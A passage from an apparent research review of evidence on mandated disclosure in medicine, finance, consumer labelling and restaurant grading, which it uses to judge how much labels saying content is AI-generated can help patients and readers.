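Professional norms may matter too. In later experiments by Sah, advisers in some settings gave less biased advice when they had to disclose, apparently because disclosing reminded them of a duty to put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in laboratories where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. That is a fair objection to applying the more favourable experiments to medicine, where a doctor with a conflict may sincerely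 believe that the sponsor's drug is best. It applies less well to *Nothing to Declare*, where most of the benefit came from advisers who gave up the conflict.

### Doctors and reviewers reading research

Medical journals have long required authors to disclose their funding, and researchers have tested what doctors do with the information. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, sent specialists in internal medicine invented abstracts describing trials of fictional drugs. The researchers randomly varied the funding disclosures and features that affected the trials' rigor, such as sample size and dropout rate.

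Physicians had more confidence in rigorous trials than in weak ones and were more willing to prescribe the drugs those trials tested. They were less willing to believe or act on a trial if a drug company had funded it. According to the lead investigator, in a press release carried by Medical Xpress (2012), they marked down good and bad trials by similar amounts. In signal detection terms, disclosure seems to have changed response bias rather than sensitivity. The physicians judged quality from the description of the methods, and the funding disclosure made them more reluctant to trust a trial whatever its quality.

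That worried the researchers, who argued that a trial's rigour should matter more than its funding (quoted in Petrie-Flom Center, 2012). But a uniform discount is not necessarily a mistake. Industry-funded trials tend to favour the sponsor even after accounting for study quality, so a doctor may have reason to doubt one whose methods look sound. The experiment cannot show whether the doctors doubted too much or too little, because the drugs were fictional and had no true effects to compare with their judgments.

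The 269 participants also knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosure, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012). Some may have given the answer they thought a responsible doctor should give. Other experiments found weaker effects. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists, disclosing industry funding did not change how reliable or relevant they found a trial of a fictional antipsychotic, but they read the abstract more critically when it reported a positive result. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a three-arm randomised trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosing funding or conflicts of interest had a large effect on their confidence in a study's conclusions.

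The best test with real work is John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*. For more than three years, the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* randomly assigned some peer reviewers to see authors' conflict disclosures and others not to. Because the researchers compared reviewers of the same manuscript, differences in quality between papers could not distort the result. Reviewers who saw the disclosures gave slightly higher ratings, averaging 2.74 out of 5 compared with 2.70 for those who did not. For papers whose authors had declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 with disclosure and 2.85 without. These differences could be due to chance. The journal's editors had earlier indicated that only a difference of about 0.4 would change their decision on a paper.

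In a follow-up survey, 78% of the reviewers who had received the disclosures remembered seeing them, and reviewers strongly believed that they could correct for a conflict once they knew about it. Yet of the 221 who answered a question about their written comments, 81% said the disclosure had not affected those comments at all. Reviewers did not mark down every conflicted paper or, as far as their scores show, pick out the biased ones. John and colleagues point out that nobody tells reviewers what to do with a disclosure, such as whether to recommend rejection or look harder at the methods.

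Many of the disclosed conflicts were also fairly innocent, which may explain some of the result. Authors declared any outside grant, and more of the conflicted papers had government funding than commercial funding. Only 115 manuscripts had commercial funding. Their average scores were almost the same with disclosure (2.88) as without it (2.85), but the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

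Researchers do seem to take disclosed conflicts into account when deciding which papers to cite. Leuz, Malani and colleagues (2023), in *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?*, studied more than 17,000 articles in seven medical journals. Articles with disclosed conflicts received over two and a half times as many citations as the others, apparently mainly because drug companies tend to fund better researchers. To separate the effect of disclosure from the quality of the researcher, they looked at authors who first disclosed a conflict after journals tightened their rules in about 2001, and tracked citations to an article each had published earlier without a disclosure. After the disclosure, citations to the earlier articles fell by up to 7% relative to articles by similar authors who never disclosed a conflict.

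The discount varied somewhat. It was larger for review articles, which leave an author more room for opinion and which many researchers consider more open to bias. This is some sign that readers distinguished between articles that were more and less likely to be biased. But the discount was also larger for less well-known researchers, and fame is a poor guide to whether a particular article is biased. The study did not measure which articles were wrong, and Leuz and colleagues call a change in readers' beliefs necessary but not sufficient for disclosure to do any good.

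### Publishing payments to doctors

The United States went further with the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, part of the 2010 health care law. The act requires drug and device companies to report their payments to doctors, including small ones such as meals, and the government publishes them in a database called Open Payments. In principle, patients can look up their own doctors there.

*US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* followed 1,388 American adults through surveys. After the payments became public, respondents reported lower trust in the medical profession and in their own doctors, whether or not they knew that their own doctor had taken money. Some of the doctors who lost trust had probably received nothing. This is about the clearest example in the medical studies of people discounting everyone alike, but it concerns attitudes. The survey did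 not show whether patients rejected more bad advice or more good advice. Disclosure does not always lower trust, either. Leuz and colleagues cite an earlier study by Sah and others in which disclosure could increase patients' trust in a source.

The law may have changed the payments themselves. A 2007 legal settlement had already forced makers of hip and knee implants to publish what they paid orthopaedic surgeons, so researchers had some data from before the Act. *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* found that the Act was associated with more non-research payments, mostly for food and drink, but a smaller typical payment. Research payments showed no such change. The researchers see this as a sign that publicity may be limiting companies' influence on doctors. If they are right, patients could benefit without using the database, much as advisees did in *Nothing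 to Declare*.

Publicity could also have the opposite effect. Aaron Mitchell, an oncologist who has studied industry payments and prescribing, suggested to MDedge (2024) that doctors might feel less bad about favouring a company's drug once the payment is public. This is the moral licensing argument again, but Mitchell was speculating and had no data on whether it happens with Open Payments.

### How AI use differs from a conflict of interest

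A conflict of interest gives an adviser a motive to skew advice, usually in a predictable direction. An estimator who learns that her adviser wants a high guess knows that the suggestion is probably too high and that she should guess lower. AI use implies neither a motive nor a direction of error. The potassium figure in a patient's AI-drafted message may be correct most of the time, but if the model misreads the blood test, the figure could be too high or too low, so the patient doesn't know which way to adjust it. When Kesselheim's physicians marked down all industry-funded trials, they could at least cite the known tendency of such trials to favour the sponsor. Someone who marked down all AI-drafted messages would need similar evidence about AI.

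The pressure to comply should also be weaker. In the experiment at the truck, people took the worse prize because a stranger would gain from it, and nobody gains in that way when a patient follows an AI-drafted message. She might still feel awkward questioning a message from her own doctor, since that could imply the doctor was careless. Some AI systems have a commercial purpose, such as a shop's chatbot that recommends the shop's products. Telling a customer that the chatbot is AI does not reveal that purpose, so she would need a conflict-of-interest disclosure as well.

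Strategic exaggeration seems less likely for the same reason, although a lawyer who expects a judge to distrust an AI-assisted brief might argue more forcefully to compensate. Moral licensing is a more serious possibility, but it would probably take the form of carelessness. Staff at a Californian clinic that attaches the AB 3030 disclaimer instead of having a clinician review the message may feel they have done their duty and stop looking for mistakes. The coin and house experiments cannot show whether this happens, because their advisers biased their advice for money and were not responsible for checking anything.

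The most encouraging result, that advisers gave up conflicts they would have had to disclose, may not apply to AI disclosure either. In *Nothing to Declare*, giving up conflicts helped advisees because the conflicts had been making the advice worse. If lawyers and doctors gave up AI so they wouldn't have to disclose it, their clients and patients would benefit only if AI had been making the work worse.

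## Did financial disclosure rules help borrowers and investors choose better?

Financial decisions are easier to judge right or wrong than medical ones. If two loans differ only in their charges, researchers can count how many borrowers pick the cheaper one. So they can test whether a disclosure improved people's choices as well as whether it changed their opinion of the adviser.

### A true figure that misled borrowers

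In 2002 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed requiring mortgage brokers, who arrange loans between borrowers and lenders, to disclose what lenders pay them. Lenders pay brokers extra for loans at higher interest rates, because those loans earn more. The broker can put this payment, called a yield spread premium, towards the borrower's up-front charges or keep it. HUD feared that many brokers were keeping it while their customers believed the brokers were finding them the best deal. Lenders who dealt directly with borrowers could earn just as much from a high rate, but the proposal would not have required them to disclose it.

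Lacko and Pappalardo (2004), in *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*, tested the idea for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency. They recruited 517 people in eight shopping malls who had recently taken out a mortgage or were looking for one. Each person saw cost sheets for two loans, identified only by letters, and said which would cost less and which they would choose. In one test, the loans differed only in up-front costs. Both were for $150,000 over 30 years at 5.75%, with the same monthly payment.

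| | Broker's loan | Direct lender's loan |
|---|---|---|
| Origination charge before the lender's payment | $4,300 | $1,500 |
| Lender's payment | −$3,100 | $0 |
| Origination charge the borrower pays | $1,200 | $1,500 |
| Other settlement charges | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total settlement charges | $2,200 | $2,500 |

The broker's loan was $300 cheaper. In two control groups, which saw the sheets without the top two rows, about 90% of people identified the cheaper loan. Among people who saw all the rows, 63% to 72% did, depending on which of three versions of the disclosure they read. People who saw the disclosure also chose the more expensive loan more often, at 16% to 27% compared with at most 3% in each control group.

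In a second test, the two loans cost the same. Nearly everyone in the control groups noticed this, but only about half the people who saw the disclosure did. Most of the others thought the direct lender's loan was cheaper. When asked to choose, roughly half picked the direct lender's loan and no more than 17% picked the broker's.

Every figure on the sheets was correct, and a borrower needed only the last row. But participants' comments suggested that some had mistaken the lender's payment for a charge they would have to pay, or had compared the $4,300 with the $1,500. Others thought the broker's loan must have a higher interest rate, although both sheets gave the same one. Explaining the term better might not have solved the problem. About a quarter of those who saw the disclosure correctly explained what it meant, but only 55% of that quarter got both cost comparisons right, compared with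 88% of the control groups.

Lacko and Pappalardo shortened the forms so that people would notice the disclosure, and they point out that fewer borrowers might read it among the papers for a real mortgage. Borrowers in the experiment also could not bargain with the broker, and HUD had hoped that bargaining would be one benefit of the disclosure. The experiment does show that a true statement about the seller's earnings can lead people to choose the worse option when they are trying to work out their own costs.

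### Redesigning the mortgage forms

The FTC next tested whether clearer information about the costs themselves would help. In *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (Lacko and Pappalardo, 2007), 819 recent mortgage customers answered questions about two hypothetical loans. Half used the standard forms, and half used a new three-page form with all the main costs on its first page. The researchers left out of the new form anything they considered confusing or less important, even if the law required it.

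People answered 61% of the questions correctly with the standard forms and 80% with the new form. The biggest improvement was in finding the total up-front charges, where the failure rate fell from 87% to 22%. The new form helped more with complicated loans than with simple ones. But most of the questions tested whether people could find and understand a figure, which is easier than choosing a loan. The share who correctly said which loan cost less rose less, from 63% to 76%.

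One loan ended with a balloon payment, a very large final instalment. The new form highlighted it, but 30% of participants missed it whichever form they used. The participants were working in a quiet room, whereas real borrowers may be short of time. People refinancing a mortgage might not receive one of the two standard forms until the closing, when they sign for the loan.

### Adding up the cost of a payday loan

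A payday loan is a small cash advance due on the borrower's next payday, usually for a fee of $15 to $17 per $100. Borrowers who can't repay often renew the loan and pay the fee again. Lenders already had to disclose the annual percentage rate (APR), which was generally above 400%. But when researchers telephoned 185 payday loan customers, about half said they did not know the typical APR, and many of the rest gave a figure close to the fee, such as 15%. When asked what it would cost to borrow $300 for three months, most of those who answered gave the fee for a single pay period.

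Bertrand and Morse (2011), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, tried to correct such mistakes in 77 shops belonging to a large American lender. Staff normally handed over the cash in a company envelope. On randomly chosen days they used envelopes printed with one of three messages:

- The dollar envelope showed the fees on a $300 payday loan rising from $45 for two weeks to $270 for three months. On a credit card, the same debt would cost $2.50 and $15.
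- The APR envelope set a payday loan's 443% beside typical rates for credit cards, car loans and subprime mortgages, the highest of which was 18%.
- The refinancing envelope showed how many times people typically renew a payday loan before paying it off.

The researchers then followed 1,441 consenting customers in the lender's records for up to about four months. Customers who had received the plain envelope borrowed in 54% of later pay periods. The dollar envelope lowered that figure by 5.9 percentage points, or about 11%. The other two messages had smaller estimated effects on how often people borrowed, and in the main analysis these could have been due to chance. However, people who received those messages did seem to borrow smaller amounts. A savings planner included in some envelopes had no detectable effect on how often people borrowed.

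The envelope came with the loan already inside, too late to affect that loan, but it could still affect the next one. These customers had taken an average of nine loans in the previous year. For many of them, a credit card wasn't a realistic alternative. Bertrand and Morse cite a survey in which 62% of payday borrowers had been turned down for one, and they included the card's cost only as a comparison. Customers could, however, pay off the debt and stop renewing it. The dollar envelope had a smaller effect in the first pay period than in the second, perhaps because people needed time to find the money.

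Borrowing fell in the trial, but borrowers may or may not have made better decisions. Someone who gives up a loan she would have renewed for months is probably better off, but someone who goes without the $300 she needs to repair the car she drives to work may not be. Bertrand and Morse take no position on whether disclosure is a sufficient remedy. They had only one lender's records, so they may have missed loans that customers took out elsewhere, although the dollar envelope had a similar effect in the few areas with little or no competition.

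### Disclosure compared with limits on fees

The Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act of 2009 allows a rarer comparison between disclosure and direct limits on what American banks could charge, because it combined the two. From February 2010, monthly statements had to show how long it would take to clear the balance with only minimum payments, and what that would cost, beside the monthly payment that would clear it in 36 months and the total cost of doing so. Banks could charge customers for exceeding their credit limit only if they had agreed to such fees in advance, and most late fees were capped at $25.

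*Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) used data on 160 million accounts at the eight largest US banks to compare changes in consumer credit cards with changes in small-business cards, which the CARD Act did not cover. It estimated that the Act's fee limits saved consumers $11.9 billion a year. The Act also required statements to show the monthly payment that would clear the balance in 36 months. This disclosure raised the share of accounts paying at about that rate by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%, but the study found no change in overall payments. The estimated interest saving from the disclosure was at most about $57 million a year, or about 0.5% of the saving from the fee limits.

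The disclosure could have influenced fewer customers than that ratio implies. The typical account was already on course to clear its balance in 15 months, so the 36-month figure was of no use to most customers. Many who banked online never opened the full statement that showed the figure. Some people who switched to the suggested payment may have been paying more before.

The fee limits saved customers money without improving their decisions. Customers paid late about as often as they would have without the fee limits, and many still went over their credit limits, but the banks charged them less for it. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that banks raised interest rates to recover the money, which critics had predicted, although their data could not rule out that banks recovered some of it this way.

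The Australian Securities and Investments Commission and the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets reached a similar view in their 2019 joint report, *Disclosure: Why it shouldn't be the default*. They argued that disclosure is necessary but often not enough to protect consumers, and that it can backfire. They did not want regulators to rely on it alone when the problem is the product or how firms sell it.

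### A shorter fund prospectus

A mutual fund's prospectus can be hundreds of pages long, and most investors do not read it before they buy. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) therefore let funds send a two-to-four-page summary instead, expecting it to help investors make better-informed decisions.

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?*, tested the summary on 186 administrative, clerical and technical staff at Harvard. Each person divided $100,000 of pretend money among four real share funds and another $100,000 among four bond funds. They later received 0.1% of the value of one of the two portfolios, or about $100, so better choices could earn them more. Some people received only the full prospectuses, some received only the summaries, and some received the summaries and could request the full prospectuses,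 though few did.

People with summary prospectuses decided faster, which is a benefit. But the funds they chose had much the same fees and past returns as those chosen by people with the full prospectuses.

Both groups also chose portfolios with needlessly high sales charges. Some shares carried a charge of between 1.75% and 5.75% on purchase. Others had no purchase charge but usually carried a 1% charge if the investor sold within a year. Half of the participants knew that their investment would last only one month, so they had good reason to avoid the purchase charge. On average, they still chose portfolios whose charges were two percentage points higher than the cheapest available. That choice would make sense only if they expected their funds to beat the cheaper ones by an implausible 24 percentage points a year.

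### What separated the useful disclosures from the others

The disclosures that helped most gave people a number they could compare without further work. The new mortgage form put the total up-front charges on one line, and the dollar envelope showed payday customers a total they had not added up themselves. The fund summaries listed fees, but readers had to combine a percentage with the length of their investment to see which shares were cheaper. Disclosing the broker's payment was worse than giving no number, because the payment was easy to compare but irrelevant to the borrower's costs.

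The timing of a disclosure matters because a borrower who learns the cost of a loan as she signs for it has little chance to look elsewhere. People also need an alternative they can act on. Payday borrowers could stop renewing their loans, but a credit card holder with no spare cash can't make a larger payment, however clearly the statement shows the savings.

These features do not guarantee success. In the fund experiment, for example, investors had the summaries in front of them and could choose cheaper shares. Credit card statements gave comparable costs every month, and many customers could presumably have paid more, but hardly any did. No experiment here varied the three features separately, so their importance is inferred from a few studies of very different products.

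A bare statement of AI use does worst on the first of them because it contains no number. A patient who reads that AI wrote the message about her potassium level can't compare its reliability with that of a nurse's message. A notice modelled on the dollar envelope would give her both error rates, such as how many of every 1,000 messages misstated a test result when AI drafted them and how many did when nurses wrote them. None of the Californian, European or Chinese rules requires anything like this.

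Timing is less of a problem, because the AB 3030 disclaimer reaches the patient before she decides about her tablets. It also comes with instructions for contacting a human, which give her an alternative, whereas a reader of an article labelled under the EU's rules has to find another source without help.

Of the financial disclosures, the disclosure of the broker's payment is most like an AI label. Both truthfully describe how a product reached the customer, and both appear on only some of the products she might compare. Nearly half of borrowers failed to see that two loans cost the same, even though the total cost was on the same sheet. A patient reading a labeled message usually has no comparable figure to correct a false impression. If AI-drafted and nurse-written messages are equally accurate, labeling only the AI-drafted ones could discourage her from following sound advice. If the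 AI-drafted ones are wrong more often, the label is relevant to her decision in a way that the broker's payment never was to the borrower's, but she still has to guess how much more often they are wrong.

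## When did consumer labels and public grades work?

Disclosure rules cover much more than loans and investments, and scholars disagree about whether they can work at all. The best-known critics are two American law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. Their paper *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) argues that such rules fail to inform people or improve their decisions, mainly because people don't read the disclosures, don't understand them or don't know what to do about them. It also puts some of the blame on the politics of passing these rules and on the incentives of the companies that have to follow them. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), a summary of the pair's book, Ben-Shahar wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

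Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Full Disclosure*, three years before the critics' article. They analysed 18 American and international policies and also found many that were ineffective or counterproductive, often because the information was incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant. But they thought disclosure could succeed if the information became, in the words of their Transparency Policy Project at Harvard, "an intrinsic part of the decision-making routines of users and disclosers". A hygiene grade in a restaurant window fits a diner's routine because she looks at the restaurant before she goes in. It fits the owner's routine too if he cleans the kitchen with the next inspection in mind.

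In The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, a reviewer of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book complained that they overreached by ignoring many situations in which disclosure seems to work. Both sides accept that many disclosure rules fail. They disagree about whether the usual cause is bad design, which lawmakers could fix, or people's limited attention and understanding, which lawmakers mostly can't.

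### Contract terms that almost nobody opens

Software licences fit the critics' account well. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Comparison shopping is easy online, so the researchers concluded that the obstacle was reading and understanding the terms.

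Bakos and colleagues tested the informed minority hypothesis, which holds that a company may improve its terms for everyone, including customers who never read them, if a few careful readers would otherwise take their business elsewhere. But only 10 to 20 of every 10,000 visitors to a company's online shop open the licence. Even if all of those readers leave, the company loses at most 0.2% of its potential customers, which gives it little reason to improve its terms.

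Making the terms easier to notice might not help much. In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler used similar data and found that a more prominent licence had little effect on how many shoppers read it. Those who read it were just as likely to buy when the terms were more one-sided. Reading the terms doesn't seem to have changed what they did, though they may not have chosen badly, since many customers are never affected by a harsh term.

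An AI label is only a few words long, so it avoids much of this problem. A patient will probably notice a disclaimer at the top of a message from her clinic, but she may still treat it as those readers treated the licence and carry on as before.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to require restaurants to display a grade from their latest hygiene inspection, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had been visiting for years, but restaurants didn't have to show diners the results before then.

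Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection results with sales tax records and hospital admissions. Before grading began, a restaurant's hygiene score made no difference to its revenue. Afterwards, a restaurant earned about 5% more with an A than with a B, so diners seem to have used the grades. Inspection scores also rose by about 5%.

Higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness, which lenient inspectors can't reduce. They found that admissions fell 20%, too much to explain only by diners switching to cleaner restaurants, and concluded that the restaurants themselves had improved.

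The Los Angeles restaurant grades became the standard example of a successful disclosure rule. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grades after the study appeared, and that even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once described the Los Angeles grades as an effective "emblem of simplification". But the hospital result did not hold up when Ho and colleagues re-examined it with data from 1983 to 2009. Shortly before the grades began, Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently because of contamination at a single large egg ranch. As the outbreak faded, illness fell across the region, and the salmonella rate fell just as far in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

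| Year | Los Angeles: salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Orange County: salmonella cases per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including northern counties that the outbreak never reached. Their data began in 1995, after the outbreak had peaked. Ho and colleagues applied the same method to the other Southern Californian counties, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. They found the same apparent effect, although none of those counties had changed its rules.

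The original statistical model also had a flaw. It used other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, as a second comparison, because restaurant grades should not affect them. The full calculation is:

effect of grades = (change in foodborne illness in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive illness in Los Angeles − change elsewhere)

Outside Los Angeles, foodborne admissions were falling while other digestive admissions were rising, but Jin and Leslie's model assumed that both followed the same trend. Between 1995 and 1999, foodborne admissions fell by about 17% after the grades began, both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California. Other digestive admissions rose by 8% or 9% in both places. Almost none of the fall in Los Angeles can therefore be attributed to the grades, yet the original model, applied to the same figures, still attributed a fall of about 24%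 to them.

In a published reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) confirmed that admissions in Los Angeles fell markedly compared with central and northern California, but not detectably compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, find this implausible because the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and illness had been falling since 1994. The benefit would also have had to appear everywhere within three months, before inspectors could have graded most of Los Angeles's 20,000 restaurants.

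The outbreak is the more convincing explanation. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so the evidence that diners responded to the grades still stands. But without the hospital result, it is unclear how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens. The Transparency Policy Project reports some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time. It also cites research by Ho that found inconsistent scoring in New York and grade inflation in San Diego, which can lead diners to rely too much on an A.

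A later project in San Francisco tested a more selective notice. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. The researchers then added an alert only for restaurants with poor conditions and high-risk violations, which reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants with an alert were also less likely to get a second one. The project measured purchase intentions, not illness, but such an alert can steer diners away from the worst kitchens without making them wary of every restaurant.

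### Report cards for heart surgeons

Unlike a restaurant, which can't choose its inspector, a surgeon can often choose the patients whose outcomes determine her grade. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, which reroutes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. In 1992 it added figures for individual surgeons, and Pennsylvania started publishing both. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but only using what their data recorded. A surgeon who examines a patient may notice other reasons he is likely to do badly.

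Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 patients who each have a 1% risk of dying and 20 who each have a 10% risk, and the official data don't show which patients are at higher risk. She can expect a death rate of 2.8%. If she turns away the 20 riskier patients, her expected rate falls to 1%, so she looks much better even though her surgical skill hasn't changed.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (*Is More Information Better?*, 2003) looked for this behaviour in the records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994. They compared trends in the two states with those in the rest of the country. They also studied everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons' preferences generally don't affect whether a heart attack patient is admitted.

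After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became about 4% to 5% less ill relative to those elsewhere, as measured by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year. Heart attack patients as a whole showed no such change. Surgeons then operated on more heart attack patients, but all the extra operations went to the healthier ones. In a survey cited by Dranove and colleagues, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

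The report cards also did some good, in that more of the severely ill heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which the researchers used as a rough stand-in for high-quality ones. But people who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack did worse overall. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from 9.4%, and their repeat heart attacks by about 0.5 points, from 5.5%. Their death rate rose detectably in only one of two versions of the analysis. Healthier patients gained slightly, and hospital spending rose for both groups. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

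Other researchers had found large drops in the death rate from bypass surgery in New York, but mostly by counting only the patients who had the operation. Turning away the sickest patients would have lowered that rate even if it left them worse off. The longer-term effects may have been better, since Dranove and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that hospitals took steps to raise quality.

Neither side of the general dispute fully anticipates this result. Surgeons and hospitals paid attention to the information, which counts against the claim that disclosure goes unused. Sicker patients still did worse, even though the information had become part of surgeons' and hospitals' routines, as Fung and colleagues recommend.

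### Warnings on almost everything

California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law, requires businesses to warn people about significant exposure to chemicals that may cause cancer or reproductive harm. It now covers about 900 chemicals. Polsky and Schwarzman (2020) describe signs everywhere, on shop shelves and in public garages, warning of chemicals "known to the State of California to cause cancer". Ajasa reports in *California's chemical warning labels are everywhere. A study finds they're working* that people joke about the warnings because they are so common.

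The law encourages businesses to warn too much. Private citizens can sue a business that fails to warn, and the law firm Seyfarth counts more than 5,000 private enforcement notices in 2024. A business that posts an unnecessary warning risks much less.

Suppose a shop sells 100 products, 5 of them dangerous, and all 5 carry a warning. If only 10 products carry a warning, a product with one has a 50% chance of being dangerous. If 90 do, that chance is 5.6%, hardly more than the 5% chance for a product picked at random. A shopper could still avoid the dangerous products by buying only the 10 without a warning, but she would have to give up most of what the shop sells.

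AI labels could go the same way if nearly every message carried one.

### Ingredients that changed

Critics of Proposition 65 say the warnings have little effect on what individuals do. The evidence about manufacturers, who can avoid the warning by reducing a chemical below the legal threshold, is better. Jennifer Ohayon, who led a 2025 study of Proposition 65, said in Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* that the law may affect companies more than consumers. Environmental Health News' *California law is pushing companies to ditch toxic chemicals* reports that nearly 80% of the companies surveyed had reformulated products, and that earlier studies found lower levels of toxic chemicals in people's bodies. But the law doesn't stop companies from switching to equally harmful substitutes.

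*Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely* lists some of the changes, including the removal of the solvent toluene from most nail polishes and lower lead levels in ceramic glazes. The list comes from the law's official website, so it isn't an independent assessment, but it shows how a warning can help someone who never sees it. A customer who buys her usual nail polish, now without toluene, is better off even though her decision hasn't changed.

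The same can happen with food, since a manufacturer can change a recipe while shoppers keep buying the same product. OEHHA's *Reducing Exposure to Proposition 65-listed Chemicals* (2025), from the state agency that administers the list, presents chocolate as a success story. In 2018, the non-profit As You Sow reached a settlement with 32 members of the confectionery industry. The resulting 2022 report identified the sources of lead and cadmium in chocolate and feasible ways to reduce them. This is weaker evidence of success than a measured fall in either metal would be. The pressure also came from a legal settlement rather than from shoppers buying less chocolate.

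OEHHA also credits the law with a major role in persuading businesses to reduce acrylamide, a chemical that forms when starchy foods are fried. The law firm Steptoe disputes the value of this in *OEHHA's Prop 65 Fact Sheet Needs a 2026 Update*, because the state listed acrylamide in food based only on animal studies. A federal injunction has since narrowed enforcement of the acrylamide warnings. If Steptoe is right, manufacturers changed their recipes without making the food any safer. In both food cases, the evidence is about what sellers did and does not show that buyers chose better.

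### Grading the work or naming the tool

A diner can use hygiene grades to tell which of two restaurants is cleaner. An AI-use disclosure is more like a sign saying that the kitchen has a dishwasher. The sign may be true and easy to read, but it helps her choose only if she knows whether dishwashers make kitchens cleaner.

A regulator could instead grade clinics on the accuracy of their AI-drafted messages. Patients would learn more from the grade, but a clinic might respond as the heart surgeons did. If it used AI only for messages about the simplest test results and had nurses write the difficult ones, its grade would improve without any patient receiving a more accurate message. The graders might also become lenient. And because a grade describes a clinic's messages in general, a patient at the top-graded clinic could still receive the wrong potassium figure.

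Proposition 65 suggests that an AI disclosure rule could help even if nobody reads the disclosures. A manufacturer can avoid a Proposition 65 warning by removing the chemical, and a California clinic can similarly avoid the AB 3030 disclaimer by having a clinician read and review the message. If clinics dislike the disclaimer enough, they may review more messages and catch more mistakes. The EU's exception for text with human review and editorial responsibility could have the same effect on publishers. The Chinese rules have no such exemption, so they give less incentive to check AI output.

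AI disclosure rules may achieve less than Proposition 65 did. A laboratory can measure the lead in a chocolate bar, but nobody can tell from a finished message whether a doctor studied it or just clicked "approve". A clinic could also respond by no longer using AI, or by putting the disclaimer on everything and changing nothing else.

If a clinic responded to a disclosure rule by reviewing AI-drafted messages more carefully, its patients would be much safer but no better at spotting mistakes. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 messages are wrong and patients accept 90% of the wrong ones, so they act on 18 mistakes. If careful review reduces the number of wrong messages to 5, patients act on only 4 or 5 mistakes, though they still accept 90% of the wrong messages they receive.

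## Do AI labels help people tell true content from false?

An AI label on a news picture describes how the picture was made, but the claim in the caption may be true or false whether the picture is a real photograph or AI-generated. To learn whether labels help readers separate true claims from false ones, researchers need to show readers both true and false claims with each kind of picture, and few have done so.

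In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) showed the same 24 simulated social media posts to 1,354 people, about half from the United States and half from the EU. Each post had a picture and a short caption, and participants said whether they believed the claim. Twelve posts used human-made pictures, six with a true claim, such as an attempt to save ballots from arson in Vancouver, Washington, and six with a false one, such as the sighting of an unknown species in Chernobyl. The other twelve used AI-made pictures, six with a true claim, such as Lady Gaga's coming appearance in the series *Wednesday*, and six with a false one, such as a migrant mob storming a hospital in Birmingham.

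The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One group saw no labels. Another saw "AI-Generated" in the corner of every AI-made picture. For the last group, a third of the pictures were mislabelled, so some human-made pictures had the label and some AI-made ones did not.

### Checking the post or following the label

Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested three hypotheses about how labels might work. Labels might remind people that posts can mislead, and so make them think harder about every post ("context-label"). They might make people think harder only about labeled posts ("image-label"). Or people might take a label as a sign that the claim is false and a missing label as a sign that it is true, without thinking any harder ("rely-on-label"). Each hypothesis predicts a different pattern of correct answers.

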